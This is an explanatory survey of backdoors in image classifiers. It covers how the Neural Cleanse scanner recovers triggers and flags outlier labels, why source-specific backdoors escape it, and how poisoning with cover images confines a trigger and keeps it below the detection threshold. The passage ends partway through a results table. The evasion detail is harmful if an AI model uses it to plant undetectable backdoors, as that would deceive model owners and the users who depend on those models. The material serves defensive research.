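# Source-specific backdoors and scanners that look for one unusually small trigger

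## Backdoors and the search for one unusually small trigger

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs the model does about as well as one without a backdoor, so testing its accuracy on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. Most published work on backdoors deals with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, also called labels. One influential way of finding backdoors in these models is based on the expectation that a picture normally needs a large change before the model assigns it to a different class, whereas a backdoor makes a small change sufficient.

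An attacker can put a backdoor in a model that classifies handwritten digits by painting a small white square in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabeling those images as 4, the target class. A model trained on the full set learns the shapes of the digits and also learns that the square means 4, so it classifies a 7 as a 4 when the square is present and correctly otherwise. Wang, Yao and colleagues built this kind of attack in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel digit images, using a 4-by-4 square and a randomly chosen target class. Their model assigned 99.90% of the images with the square to the target class and classified 98.54% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.88% for a model without the backdoor.

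Physical objects can serve as triggers too. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a detector of US traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a small sticker. They put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled the sign in the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The defender usually has to look for a backdoor after the model has been trained. A company that pays an outside firm to train its model, or downloads one from a public repository, receives the finished network without the training data, so it cannot search the training images for a trigger such as a white square. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the model, computing power, and a set of correctly labelled clean images. *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues,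 2025), describes a clean set of images held back from training as standard in the literature. Nearly 60% of the defences it reviews work on a model after training has finished. The defender therefore works with a network with K classes and N clean images per class, where N may be small.

### Universal and source-specific backdoors

The white square in the digit example creates a universal, or source-agnostic, backdoor because it sends an image of any digit to the target class. A source-specific backdoor, which some papers call partial or label-specific, should work only on images from the source classes, which the attacker chooses. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a backdoor that activates only when an image both carries the trigger and comes from a source class. A triggered image from any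 other class keeps its usual label. If 7 were the only source class, the white square would make the model classify a 7 as a 4 but would not change how it classifies a 3.

The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* makes the same distinction but calls the two kinds class-agnostic and class-specific. It notes that most attacks and countermeasures up to then concerned the class-agnostic case.

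Checking whether a backdoor is source-specific takes two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images from the source classes that the model assigns to the target class. Leakage is the same share for triggered images from the remaining classes. An attacker who trains a backdoor for a single source class may still produce a trigger that works on nearly all images, which makes the backdoor universal in practice.

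In early experiments, Gu and colleagues ran all 90 attacks that make a model label one MNIST digit as another, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The model failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of the triggered images. They reported that figure only for the source digit, so their results do not settle whether the pixel also redirected the other eight digits.

Source-specific backdoors are easy to confuse with sample-specific ones, in which the trigger changes from one image to the next. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) proposed such an attack when most others used the same trigger on every image. The two properties are independent. For example, a fixed white square that works only on images of the digit 7 is source-specific but not sample-specific.

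### How Neural Cleanse recovers a trigger

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as a division of the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. In a clean model, pushing every 0, 1, 2 and so on into the region for 4 takes a substantial change. A universal backdoor adds a shortcut, since the white square alone now carries any image across. Write |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger and δ(t) for the size of the smallest change that moves images from all other classes into class t. If t is the target class, then

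δ(t) ≤ |T|

This inequality holds by definition because the trigger is itself a change that causes the misclassification, so the smallest such change cannot be larger. The method also needs |T| to be far smaller than δ for every other class, which is an expectation about attackers and models. Wang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that attackers want to avoid notice.

The defender does not know the trigger and cannot try every possible one. Trigger inversion replaces guesswork with optimisation: starting from clean images, it adjusts a pattern step by step until the pattern sends them to a given class, while keeping it as small as possible. Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and sets how strongly the pattern covers the original image x. The stamped image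 x′ is, pixel by pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0 and takes the pattern's value where m is 1. For the attacker's white square, the mask is 1 in sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else. Neural Cleanse also allows values between 0 and 1, because the optimiser can only improve a mask by changing it gradually.

For a suspected target class t, the search then looks for the m and Δ that minimise, over the clean images,

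ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the stamped image, and ℓ is the classification loss (cross-entropy), which is small when the model confidently assigns x′ to t. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values. The weight λ sets how much reliability the search trades for a smaller mask.

The L1 norm ignores the colours in Δ and measures only how many pixels the trigger covers and how strongly. A solid 4-by-4 square has a norm of 16. A faint tint of strength 0.1 over all 784 pixels of a digit image has a norm of 78.4, although a person might well notice the square and overlook the tint.

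A fixed λ would make the results hard to compare, since one label might end up with a tiny mask that works half the time and another with a large mask that always works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images flip to the class under test. In *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), the published code for this step, λ starts at zero, which lets the search find any pattern that works, however large. After ten consecutive steps at 99% or better, the program sets λ to a small positive value and begins to penalize mask size. From then on, it raises λ after ten consecutive steps at or above 99% and lowers it after ten consecutive steps below 99%. The program stores the smallest mask that meets the 99% threshold. It can stop early once λ has moved in both directions and the best mask has stopped shrinking appreciably.

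A working trigger exists for every label. If the target label is 4, for example, the mask can cover the entire image and the pattern can be a picture of a 4. Finding a trigger is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the trigger is unusually small. To compare sizes, Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every label and collects K masks, one per label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor. A faster version stops all the searches early, then finishes only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for comparison, which reduced the total time to 1.3 hours.

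### The outlier test

What remains is to decide whether the smallest of the K masks is abnormally small, a step that amounts to a label-outlier test. Wang and colleagues measure the spread of the sizes by the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To compute it, take the median of the mask sizes, find the distance of each size from that median, and take the median of those distances. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

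anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It classifies the model as backdoored if it flags at least one label.

Suppose a scan of a model that classifies the ten digits returns masks of size 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 84. The median is 71. The distances from it are 59, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 13, and their median is 7. The test divides each distance by 1.4826 × 7, or about 10.4. The smallest mask scores 59 / 10.4, about 5.7, so the test flags its label. The next smallest, at 60, scores only about 1.1.

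The test uses the median and the MAD because a single extreme value barely changes them. In the same invented example, the mean is 66 and the standard deviation is about 20, because the one tiny mask lowers the mean and widens the spread. With those statistics, the backdoored label would score about 2.7. Using medians still misses a backdoor whose mask is not unusually small. If the backdoored label had needed a mask of 55 instead of 12, its index would have been about 1.5 and the model would have passed.

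The test also needs enough labels to compare. Qiu and colleagues proved that it can never flag a model with two classes. With two mask sizes, the median is midway between them, so each size's distance from the median and the MAD both equal half the gap. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, regardless of the mask sizes.

### Results on universal backdoors

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four had a white square covering roughly 1% of the image as their trigger: the digit reader, a classifier of 43 German traffic signs, and two face recognisers, with 65 and 1,283 people. The other two were face recognisers with 2,622 people and larger triggers, which an earlier research group had designed to strongly activate particular neurons. All six backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The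 scores still separated the two groups when the defender had only half of the test images, or about five per person for the 65-person model.

The test was more reliable at flagging a backdoored model than at identifying the target label. In the 1,283-person model it flagged the true target along with 23 other labels, and in one of the 2,622-person models it flagged one label that was not a target. Wang and colleagues consider these extra labels to be ones that really are easier to reach than the rest. They also give a label with an index above 2 a probability of over 95% of being an outlier, which is best treated as a rule of thumb. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% would fall that far below the centre, so a clean model with 1,283 labels would produce about 29 false alarms. The clean face model produced none. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, mask sizes cannot be negative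 and their distribution is skewed.

The recovered triggers were often smaller than the real ones, as the inequality permits. For the digit model, the attacker's square had a norm of 16 and the recovered mask had a norm of 12. For one of the 2,622-person models, the attacker's trigger had a norm of 3,481, but the search found a mask with a norm of 311, in a different part of the image, that set off the same backdoor.

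Later tests on universal backdoors gave less consistent results. Qiu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on four large networks, each trained on two data sets, with a simple patch covering 3.5% of the image. It distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight cases, yet they still judged it the most robust of the three detectors they examined. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found nearly the reverse, with Neural Cleanse detecting backdoors in larger models and often missing them in smaller ones. They attribute the misses to searches that get stuck on a mediocre pattern, since even clean models have patterns that make them misclassify many images. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and network size alone evidently does not determine whether Neural Cleanse works.

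Two recent papers report conditions under which comparing mask sizes fails. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), before compression, a model backdoored with a 3-by-3 white square had a distinctly smaller mask for the target class than for the other classes. After the model was compressed to 8-bit numbers, the mask size was exactly 27.9 for all ten classes. Identical values suggest that the optimiser never changed the masks, which would be a fault in the search and not evidence about the backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The search found effective triggers for every class, and the paper concludes that the method could not separate clean models from backdoored ones.

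### The premise

Neural Cleanse rests on the premise that a single target label has a small trigger that works on inputs from everywhere.

Wang and colleagues tested the scanner against larger triggers and against multiple backdoors in one model. On the traffic-sign model, which takes 32 by 32 pixel images, white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels produced masks that did not stand out from those of the clean labels. Planting separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 signs also defeated the outlier test, because small masks were no longer rare. The search still recovered the correct trigger for each infected label, so a patient defender could have inspected the patterns by eye.

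A source-specific backdoor breaks the assumption that a trigger works on inputs from every class. If the white square turns only 7s into 4s, there may be no small pattern that turns every digit into a 4, so the mask for label 4 can be as large as the masks for other labels. Wang and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed searching separately for each pair of source and target classes.

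## Theory: why a trigger limited to some classes escapes, and how many searches pairs require

Neural Cleanse relies on the inequality δ(t) ≤ |T|: the smallest change that moves images of every other class into the target class t is no larger than the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues derive it by starting with a single class. Write δ(s→t) for the size of the smallest change that moves the images of class s into class t. If the trigger sends images of s to t, then

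δ(s→t) ≤ |T|

They then extend the bound from one class to all classes, reasoning that attackers intend a trigger to work on any input. This extension fails for a source-specific backdoor, where the bound holds only for pairs of a source class and the target.

Suppose the white square turns only 7s into 4s. Then δ(7→4) is at most 16, the norm of the square. The square does nothing to a 0 or a 3, so δ(0→4) and δ(3→4) can be as large as in a clean model. A pattern that turns every digit into a 4 must also work on the digit that is hardest to turn, which gives a lower bound:

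δ(t) ≥ the largest δ(s→t) over all classes s other than t

A universal backdoor makes all nine of these values small. A backdoor for 7s alone shrinks only one of them, so the largest stays the same unless 7 is the hardest digit, in which case the next hardest sets the bound. Wang and colleagues do not state this lower bound, but it follows from the definitions. It is slightly too strict for the real search, which has to flip only 99% of the images. With nine equally large classes, a pattern could flip 99% of the images and still miss 9% of one class, but it could not skip a whole class. In the face model with 1,283 people, a pattern could skip about twelve people, who make up 1% of the images, so sparing twelve people would not help an attacker evade the scanner.

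Wang and colleagues note that an attacker might deliberately limit a trigger to certain classes, and that a poorly trained trigger might fail on some classes by accident. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) concludes from the inequality that Neural Cleanse will miss a backdoor with a single source class, and supports this with a test in which class 4 was the only source and class 7 was the target. Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 1 and 2 instead.

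### A backdoor that the outlier test misses

A confined trigger falls far short of the required 99%. A defender with N clean images of each digit tests label 4 on the 9N images of the other digits. If the white square works perfectly on 7s and on nothing else, it flips N of those images, or one ninth. Even if the search finds the square, it cannot stop there, because at 11% success the program keeps lowering the penalty on mask size. The mask then grows until the other eight digits flip as well.

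In the invented scan of a ten-digit model, label 4 had a mask of 12 and the other nine masks ran from 60 to 84. Suppose the backdoor is now confined to 7s and the mask for label 4 has to grow to 58. The median is still 71 and the MAD is still 7, so the score falls from about 5.7 to

13 / (1.4826 × 7) ≈ 1.25

and the model passes. Label 4 still has the smallest mask, but it is no further from the median than the largest one, at 84. To be an outlier in this scan, a mask would have to be smaller than about 50.

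The backdoor itself is as strong as before. A search that used only images of 7s could still find the mask of 12.

A defender might try to make the label search work by lowering the 99% requirement. Wang and colleagues report that detection is not sensitive to this threshold, which makes sense for a universal trigger that flips nearly every image anyway. For the confined square, the threshold would have to drop to about 11%. A pattern for label 4 would then need to flip only one digit's worth of images, and the search could pick the easiest digit, perhaps the 9s. The lower threshold applies to every other label too, so all ten masks shrink, and the backdoor's mask has to stand out among patterns that exploit ordinary resemblances between digits.

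### More source classes, and leakage

If a backdoor has S source classes of equal size and never affects the others, its trigger flips a share S/(K − 1) of the images in the label search. In a ten-class model, that is 33% for three source classes and 89% for eight. The trigger alone meets the 99% requirement only if the backdoor covers all nine non-target classes. Still, the mask should tend to shrink as the attacker adds source classes, because the rest of the pattern has fewer classes to flip.

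An experiment by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, fits this expectation. They trained 60 backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Twenty had one source class, twenty had three and twenty had nine. The triggers were faint changes to pixel values, whereas Neural Cleanse assumes a patch. One scanner they ran searched once per label and weighted all the other classes equally, as Neural Cleanse does, but it measured trigger size by a different norm and required only 90% success. It detected the backdoor and identified the right target in 4 of the 20 models with one source class, 13 of those with three, and all 20 with nine.

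The 13 detections need some explaining. Three source classes supply a third of the images, which is well short of 90%. Either the pattern had little left to do once the trigger had dealt with those three, or the trigger also worked on classes that the attacker had not chosen. The second possibility is leakage. If a is the attack success rate and ℓ the average leakage, the trigger flips a share

[S·a + (K − 1 − S)·ℓ] / (K − 1)

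of the images. With ten classes, one source class and a perfect attack, leakage of 50% raises the share from 11% to 56%. Reaching 99% takes leakage of nearly 99%, at which point the backdoor is universal in all but name. So leakage rarely restores the original bound. But the outlier test doesn't need a mask as small as the trigger. In the invented scan, leakage that brought the mask for label 4 down from 58 to 48 would lift its score to about 2.2, and the test would flag it.

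Leakage is plausible because the simplest form of the attack does little to prevent it. If every training image with a white square is labelled 4, the square alone predicts the label, and the model can fit these labels without distinguishing 7s from other digits. Xiang and colleagues suggest this explanation in *L-RED*. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis had earlier attributed leakage to classes that resemble the source class, in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2020). The same paper describes how an attacker could suppress leakage, so a defender cannot count on it. The attacker adds cover images to the training set, which come from the other classes and carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

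### Counting searches

Wang and colleagues propose a pair search that uses images of one source class at a time, then compares the trigger sizes across pairs with an outlier test. They planted a backdoor for one pair of digits in MNIST and report that this method detected it, but they give no scores.

With K classes, a scanner needs K searches to test every target label but K(K − 1) to test every source-target pair, because each target has K − 1 possible sources.

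| Classes (K) | Searches by label | Searches by pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |

The last row is the face model that Neural Cleanse scanned in 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per search. At that rate, searching all the pairs would take about 278 days on the same graphics processor.

The scanner in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes both kinds of search, for a total of K + K(K − 1) = K² candidates. In principle, searching the pairs alone would be enough, because a universal backdoor makes δ(s→t) small for every source class and so produces K − 1 small masks with the same target.

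Searching pairs also gives the outlier test more sizes to compare, which Xiang and colleagues count as an advantage in their study of trained classifiers. If the attacker has a single target class, at least (K − 1)² of the K(K − 1) sizes come from pairs without a backdoor. In a ten-class model, that is at least 81 examples of normal sizes, compared with nine for a label search. A two-class model gains nothing, because it has two pairs and two labels.

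But more sizes also mean more chances for an innocent pair to look abnormal. If the sizes were independent and normally distributed, so that the test flagged each innocent one 2.3% of the time, a clean ten-class model would raise a false alarm about 21% of the time with ten labels and about 87% of the time with 90 pairs. Real mask sizes are neither independent nor normal, so these figures only indicate the direction of the problem. Xiang and colleagues replace the fixed cut-off with one that depends on the number of pairs. They take the reciprocal of each size, so that a small pattern gives a large value r, and fit a distribution G to the values that should be normal. The probability that the largest of all K(K − 1) values would reach r in a clean model is

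1 − G(r)^(K(K−1))

and they report a backdoor if it is below 5%. For ten classes, a single pair must then be so extreme that a normal pair would match it about once in 1,750 cases. For 1,000 classes the figure is about once in 20 million, which leaves much less room for error in the fitted distribution.

### Counting backpropagations

The estimate of 278 days assumes that a search over one class takes as long as a search over 1,282 classes. Xiang and colleagues count the work differently. Most of the computing goes into backpropagation, a backward pass through the network that calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the output. By their count each image requires two of these per iteration. One iteration of a label search uses the images of all K − 1 other classes, and one iteration of a pair search uses the N images of a single class. If every search takes T iterations, the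 totals are

labels: K searches × 2(K − 1)N × T = 2NTK(K − 1)

pairs: K(K − 1) searches × 2N × T = 2NTK(K − 1)

With ten classes and 100 images per class, both methods need 18,000 backpropagations to advance all their searches by one iteration. The pair method runs nine times as many searches, but each uses a ninth as many images.

Xiang and colleagues add that T is usually larger for the label search, because a pattern that works on nine classes is harder to find than a pattern that works on one, particularly when the backdoor has a single source class. On their ten-class models, the pair search finished somewhat sooner than Neural Cleanse.

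The two ways of counting are compatible because they make different assumptions about computing time. Counting backpropagations is right when time is proportional to the number of images and each iteration goes through all of them, whereas counting searches is right when every search takes a fixed time, for instance because it runs for a set number of iterations on batches of a set size. A graphics processor also handles many images in parallel, so an iteration on five images may take nearly as long as one on fifty. With few images per class, splitting the work into pairs leaves much of the processor idle.

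The two counts are far apart for the face model. If each iteration of the label search had gone through images of all 1,282 other people, a pair search doing the same total work would also take 5.2 hours. That would leave about a hundredth of a second per pair, which is unrealistic for an optimisation of several hundred iterations. The true time would fall somewhere between 5.2 hours and 278 days, and the fixed overhead of each search would push it towards the upper end.

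Recent evaluations tend to reflect the number of searches required. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on image models called vision transformers, ran Neural Cleanse for 300 iterations per label on models with 1,000 classes. To save computation, it scanned only 100 labels and made sure the true target was among them, which a real defender could not do. Scanning all 1,000 labels would have taken 300,000 iterations, and scanning all source-target pairs would have taken almost 300 million.

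Equal work also requires equal N, but Xiang and the same two colleagues point out in their later paper, *L-RED*, that a label search pools its images, so only the total of (K − 1)N has to be large, while a pair search has only N images. If N is too small, a tiny pattern may flip all of them even where there is no backdoor, and the backdoored pair no longer stands out. With one image per class, each pair search looks for a change that fools the model on a single picture, and such changes are often very small in clean models too. In the earlier study, detection by pairs exceeded 80% with ten images per class and levelled off above 25.

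Much of the apparent equality disappears if every search, by label or by pair, needs M images to give a reliable trigger size. A label search then needs only M/(K − 1) images per class, while a pair search needs M. The totals become 2MTK for label searches and 2MTK(K − 1) for pair searches, so searching by pair again takes K − 1 times as much computation. It also needs far more data. At 25 images per class, a model with 1,000 classes requires 25,000 clean images, whereas a label search with one image per class already has 999 to work with. Using the same M for both is a simplification, since a pattern that must work on many classes may need more examples than one that must work on a single class. The equal count applies best to a defender who already has plenty of images of each class and would use them all in either search.

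### Could divide and conquer avoid the extra factor?

Wang and colleagues say that searching over pairs multiplies the computation by K, and suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce that factor to log K. They do not describe the algorithm, and they leave its evaluation to future work. No one seems to have published a test of it. Yao's doctoral dissertation, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), covers the same work. It repeats the passage on partial backdoors without the suggestion, and lists the amount of computation required among the limitations of Neural Cleanse.

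The most natural reading is that the defender searches by halves. For a given target, the defender splits the source classes into two groups, finds the smallest pattern for each, keeps the group whose pattern is smaller, and splits again until one class remains. With the face model's 1,282 possible sources, each target would take eleven rounds of two searches. All targets together would take about 28,000 searches, or just under five days at 14.6 seconds each. With ten classes, halving saves almost nothing, because each target would still take eight searches (four rounds of two) instead of nine.

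This version would probably fail, although that is an inference from the lower bound on δ(t) and not an experimental result. A pattern that must move a whole group of classes is at least as large as the one its hardest member requires, so a single easy member barely affects the result. Pooled blood testing works because the opposite is true there, and one infected sample turns the pool positive. In the first round on the face model, the source class would be one of 641 classes in its half. The sizes for the two halves would mostly reflect the other people in them, and the choice between the halves would be close to random. The procedure would work better if the backdoor had many source classes or leaked heavily, but an ordinary label search also has a fair chance in those cases.

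Lowering the required success rate for large groups would let a pattern that works on only one class qualify. The defender would then have to discard half of the candidates based on whichever class was easiest to misclassify, and early results can be misleading. Shen and colleagues describe a related failure in a model with 14 labels and a universal backdoor. After ten optimisation steps, they kept only the five labels with the smallest masks. The target label was discarded because its mask was still larger than most of the others.

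Xiang and colleagues take a more gradual route in *L-RED*. Their method runs one search per label but gives each possible source class s a weight w(s), with the weights adding up to 1. Let q(s) be the share of images of s that the current pattern sends to the label under test. The search looks for the smallest pattern that satisfies

Σ w(s) · q(s) ≥ 0.9

At the start all classes have equal weight, as in Neural Cleanse. As the pattern improves, the program shifts weight towards the classes that flip most readily. If the square turns only 7s into 4s, most of the weight should end up on 7, and the search then needs only a small pattern that flips 7s. Xiang and colleagues decided against giving the leading class all the weight immediately, because a class that is not one of the backdoor's sources can lead for a while in early iterations, and the search would then be stuck with it.

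With eight images per class, the weighted search detected all 60 backdoors, of which the equally weighted search had detected 37. It needed only K searches, so it removed the extra factor on these models. The tests covered faint perturbations. Xiang and colleagues leave to later work the extension to visible patches, the kind of trigger for which Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse.

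## Poisoning experiments: does a trigger stay within its source classes?

When an attacker poisons images from only one class, the trigger alone predicts the target label, so nothing in the training data confines the backdoor to that class.

### Poisoning a single class

In *Demon in the Variant* (preprint 2019, USENIX Security 2021), Tang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a trigger planted in one class also works on others. They used GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes and 39,209 training images. They pasted a small box onto 200 images of one class (0.5% of the data), gave those images the target label and trained a network on the whole set. Averaged over five repetitions, the box sent 99.6% of images from the source class and 54.6% of images across all classes to the target. The second figure includes the source class, but excluding it would lower the figure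 by only about one percentage point if all classes were the same size.

They then added poisoned images, either more from the same class or 200 from each additional class. The table shows the share of triggered images, across all classes, that the model classified as the target class.

| Poisoned images | All from one class | 200 from each of several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | – |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
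| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

Each row holds the number of poisoned images fixed, so the difference between the columns comes from the variety of source classes. Presumably the network can tie its response to a particular sign when the box always appears on that sign, but poisoned images of ten different signs have only the box and the target label in common. With ten source classes, leakage into the other classes is roughly 95%, so the backdoor is close to universal even though the attacker poisoned fewer than a quarter of the classes.

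Tang and colleagues also pasted the box onto random pictures that belonged to none of the 43 classes. Even networks whose training data included 200 poisoned images from one class assigned 98.7% of these pictures to the target. The researchers conclude that the network links the box to the target label independently of the sign it sits on.

Xiang and colleagues independently found leakage in their study of trained classifiers and called it collateral damage. They trained 25 CIFAR-10 models with a trigger that altered four pixels and another 25 with a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. They added 1,000 automobile images with the trigger, labeled "truck", to each training set. On average, the four-pixel attack succeeded on 97.8% of triggered automobiles and the chessboard attack on 97.4%. The researchers then put each model's trigger on 1,000 test images from each of the eight remaining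 classes, which gave 200 leakage rates per trigger type. Many of the models classified a substantial share of images from these unpoisoned classes as trucks. The 200 rates are not fully independent, because they come from the same eight classes under the same attack, repeated 25 times.

For some classes the leakage was nearly complete. The pair search that Xiang and colleagues were testing also flags the most suspicious source class. Whenever it flagged the wrong source for one of these backdoors, the flagged class had a leakage rate above 88.4%. Calling that a mistake is a little harsh, since the trigger did work on the class. But Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a pair search has trouble distinguishing a leaky backdoor with one intended source from a backdoor with several.

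Resemblance to the source class, their explanation for leakage, can't fully explain it in the traffic-sign models. These models assigned almost all pictures of nothing in particular to the target class, even though such pictures resemble no source class.

A simplified model is consistent with both findings. Suppose the white square adds 10 points to a digit network's score for 4, whatever else is in the image. Without the square, the correct class outscores 4 by 6 points on an image of a 7, by 8 on a 3 and by 12 on a 0. Adding the square then makes the network classify 7s as 4s, as the attacker wanted, and 3s as well, but not 0s. In an image with no digit, no class has a lead over 4 to overcome, so the network almost always outputs 4. Training on poisoned 7s pushes the bonus above 6 but does nothing to keep it below 8.

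Under this explanation, the trigger leaks to classes that the network already scores close to the target, whereas Xiang and colleagues emphasize closeness to the source. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because automobiles and trucks resemble each other.

### How cover images confine a trigger

Cover images carry the trigger, here a square, but keep their correct labels. If some 3s and 0s are cover images, the rule "a square means 4" misclassifies them, so the network has to learn a rule that also depends on the digit.

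In the invented example, a smaller bonus would be enough. Any bonus between 6 and 8 points flips the 7s without flipping the 3s or 0s, but only because the 7s had the smallest lead. If the attacker had chosen the 0s as the source class, the bonus would have to be above 12 to flip them and below 8 to leave the 3s unchanged, which is impossible. The network would then have to make the effect of the square depend on the shape beneath it, by learning that a square and a 0 together mean 4, though neither does alone.

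Tang and colleagues call poisoning with cover images a targeted contamination attack, or TaCT. In their traffic-sign experiments, mislabelled images from one source class made up 2% of the training data and cover images another 0.1%, or about forty photographs. The network assigned 97.0% of triggered source images to the target and misclassified 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Without cover images, a similar amount of poison from one class had redirected around 60% of all images. Raising the share of cover images to 1% lowered the error rate outside the source class to 4.7%, and most of that drop came while the share was still small.

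Some of that last 4.7% may be unrelated to the backdoor. Tang and colleagues say these images were misclassified, but don't specify that they were all assigned to the target class. The same network misclassified about 3.5% of clean images, so if the 4.7% counts every kind of error, ordinary mistakes could account for most of it.

The attack success rate barely reflects how much a trigger leaks beyond its source classes. It was 99.6% in the network whose trigger redirected more than half of all images, and between 96.3% and 98.0% in the networks with cover images. Anyone who saw only those percentages would think the two backdoors were of the same kind, and might even judge the leaky one the better example of a source-specific attack. Accuracy on clean images doesn't distinguish them either, since it stayed between 96% and 97% throughout.

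The difference does appear inside the network. The last layer before the output turns each image into a long list of numbers, its representation, from which the network computes its scores. Tang and colleagues compared the representations of genuine target images with those of triggered images that the network assigned to the target. They plotted the representations along their first two principal components, the directions in which the points vary most.

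In networks trained without cover images, the genuine and triggered images formed separate groups. Triggered images from two source classes partly overlapped, which suggests that the box had largely overridden the difference between the signs. In networks trained with cover images, the genuine and triggered images mixed together. Tang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the trigger no longer dominates the representation and that the content of the image also matters.

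The two groups may overlap less than the plot suggests, because it shows only two directions and the groups may differ in others. They cannot coincide completely, since SCAn, a detector from the same paper, separates them using statistics from every class.

### How much other attacks leak

Measurements from other settings fall between these extremes, and a few fall below them. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) defends a model by cutting the most influential region out of each incoming image and painting over the gap before the model classifies it. One of the attacks it was tested on was a partial backdoor in a face recogniser with 170 people, 50 of whom were picked at random as sources. The trigger worked on 97.95% of images of those 50 people, but it also had a success rate of up to 17.7% on people outside the group.

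Leakage of "up to 17.7%" is low for a trigger trained on 50 of 170 classes, which the traffic-sign results suggest should be nearly universal. The wording also suggests that 17.7% is the worst of several cases and that the average was lower. Doan and colleagues say only that they poisoned a subset of 50 labels, so it is hard to tell whether cover images, the trigger or the nature of faces limited the leakage. Their own defence, cutting and repainting, worked less well against the partial backdoor, reducing its success rate to about 15%, compared with almost zero for universal triggers.

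The lowest figures come from *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), which studies poisoned images that change appearance when resized. In a face recogniser with one person as the source, the trigger worked on 0.6% to 1.7% of images of other people, depending on the number of cover images.

Confining a backdoor to its source class can make it less effective there. In *CASSOCK*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that an ordinary cover-image backdoor in a face recogniser had a low success rate on its source class once they suppressed its leakage. In the traffic-sign networks, however, the backdoor's success rate held steady while errors elsewhere fell by more than half.

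Leakage remains a problem for attackers in newer kinds of model, such as spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses over time. *T-Backdoor* (2026) hides triggers in the timing or rate of those pulses and tests them on CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with a camera that registers changes in brightness. With three source classes, the three types of trigger succeeded on 79% to 84% of source inputs and on 27% to 41% of inputs from other classes. The paper concedes that its training method needs further work for source-specific attacks. The models classified only about two thirds of clean inputs correctly, and about half of those from the source classes, so both success rates include many ordinary misclassifications as well as the effect of the trigger.

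Some attack papers now try to reduce leakage directly. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses real objects as triggers and argues that an attacker has a practical reason to confine their effect to the source classes. If the system mistakes an innocent person wearing a similar object for the target, someone may become suspicious. The paper calls the leakage rate the suspicion rate and proposes adding a term to the attacker's objective that pushes triggered images from other classes away from the target.

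The "false trigger rate" in *T-Backdoor* and the "false positive rate" in *CASSOCK* both measure leakage. In the paper on physical triggers, however, "false positive rate" concerns source-class images that contain an object merely resembling the trigger.

Backdoors can be source-specific to different degrees. Among those with a single source class, measured rates of leakage into other classes run from under 1% to over 50%. A paper that poisons one class and reports only attack success doesn't measure this leakage. Gu and colleagues, for example, left it unmeasured for their 90 single-pixel attacks. The omission matters most in tests of scanners. If a label search catches a nominally source-specific backdoor, that backdoor may leak into most of the other classes, in which case the result is little evidence that the search would catch one confined to its source class.

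### Neural Cleanse on confined triggers

Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors that they had confined to one source class using cover images from two other classes. They trained 1,376 traffic-sign networks, 32 for each of the 43 target classes, with four trigger patterns in eight positions each. They then ran the original Neural Cleanse code and counted the labels whose anomaly index exceeded its usual threshold of 2.

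| | True target labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Index above 2 | 89 | 3,096 |
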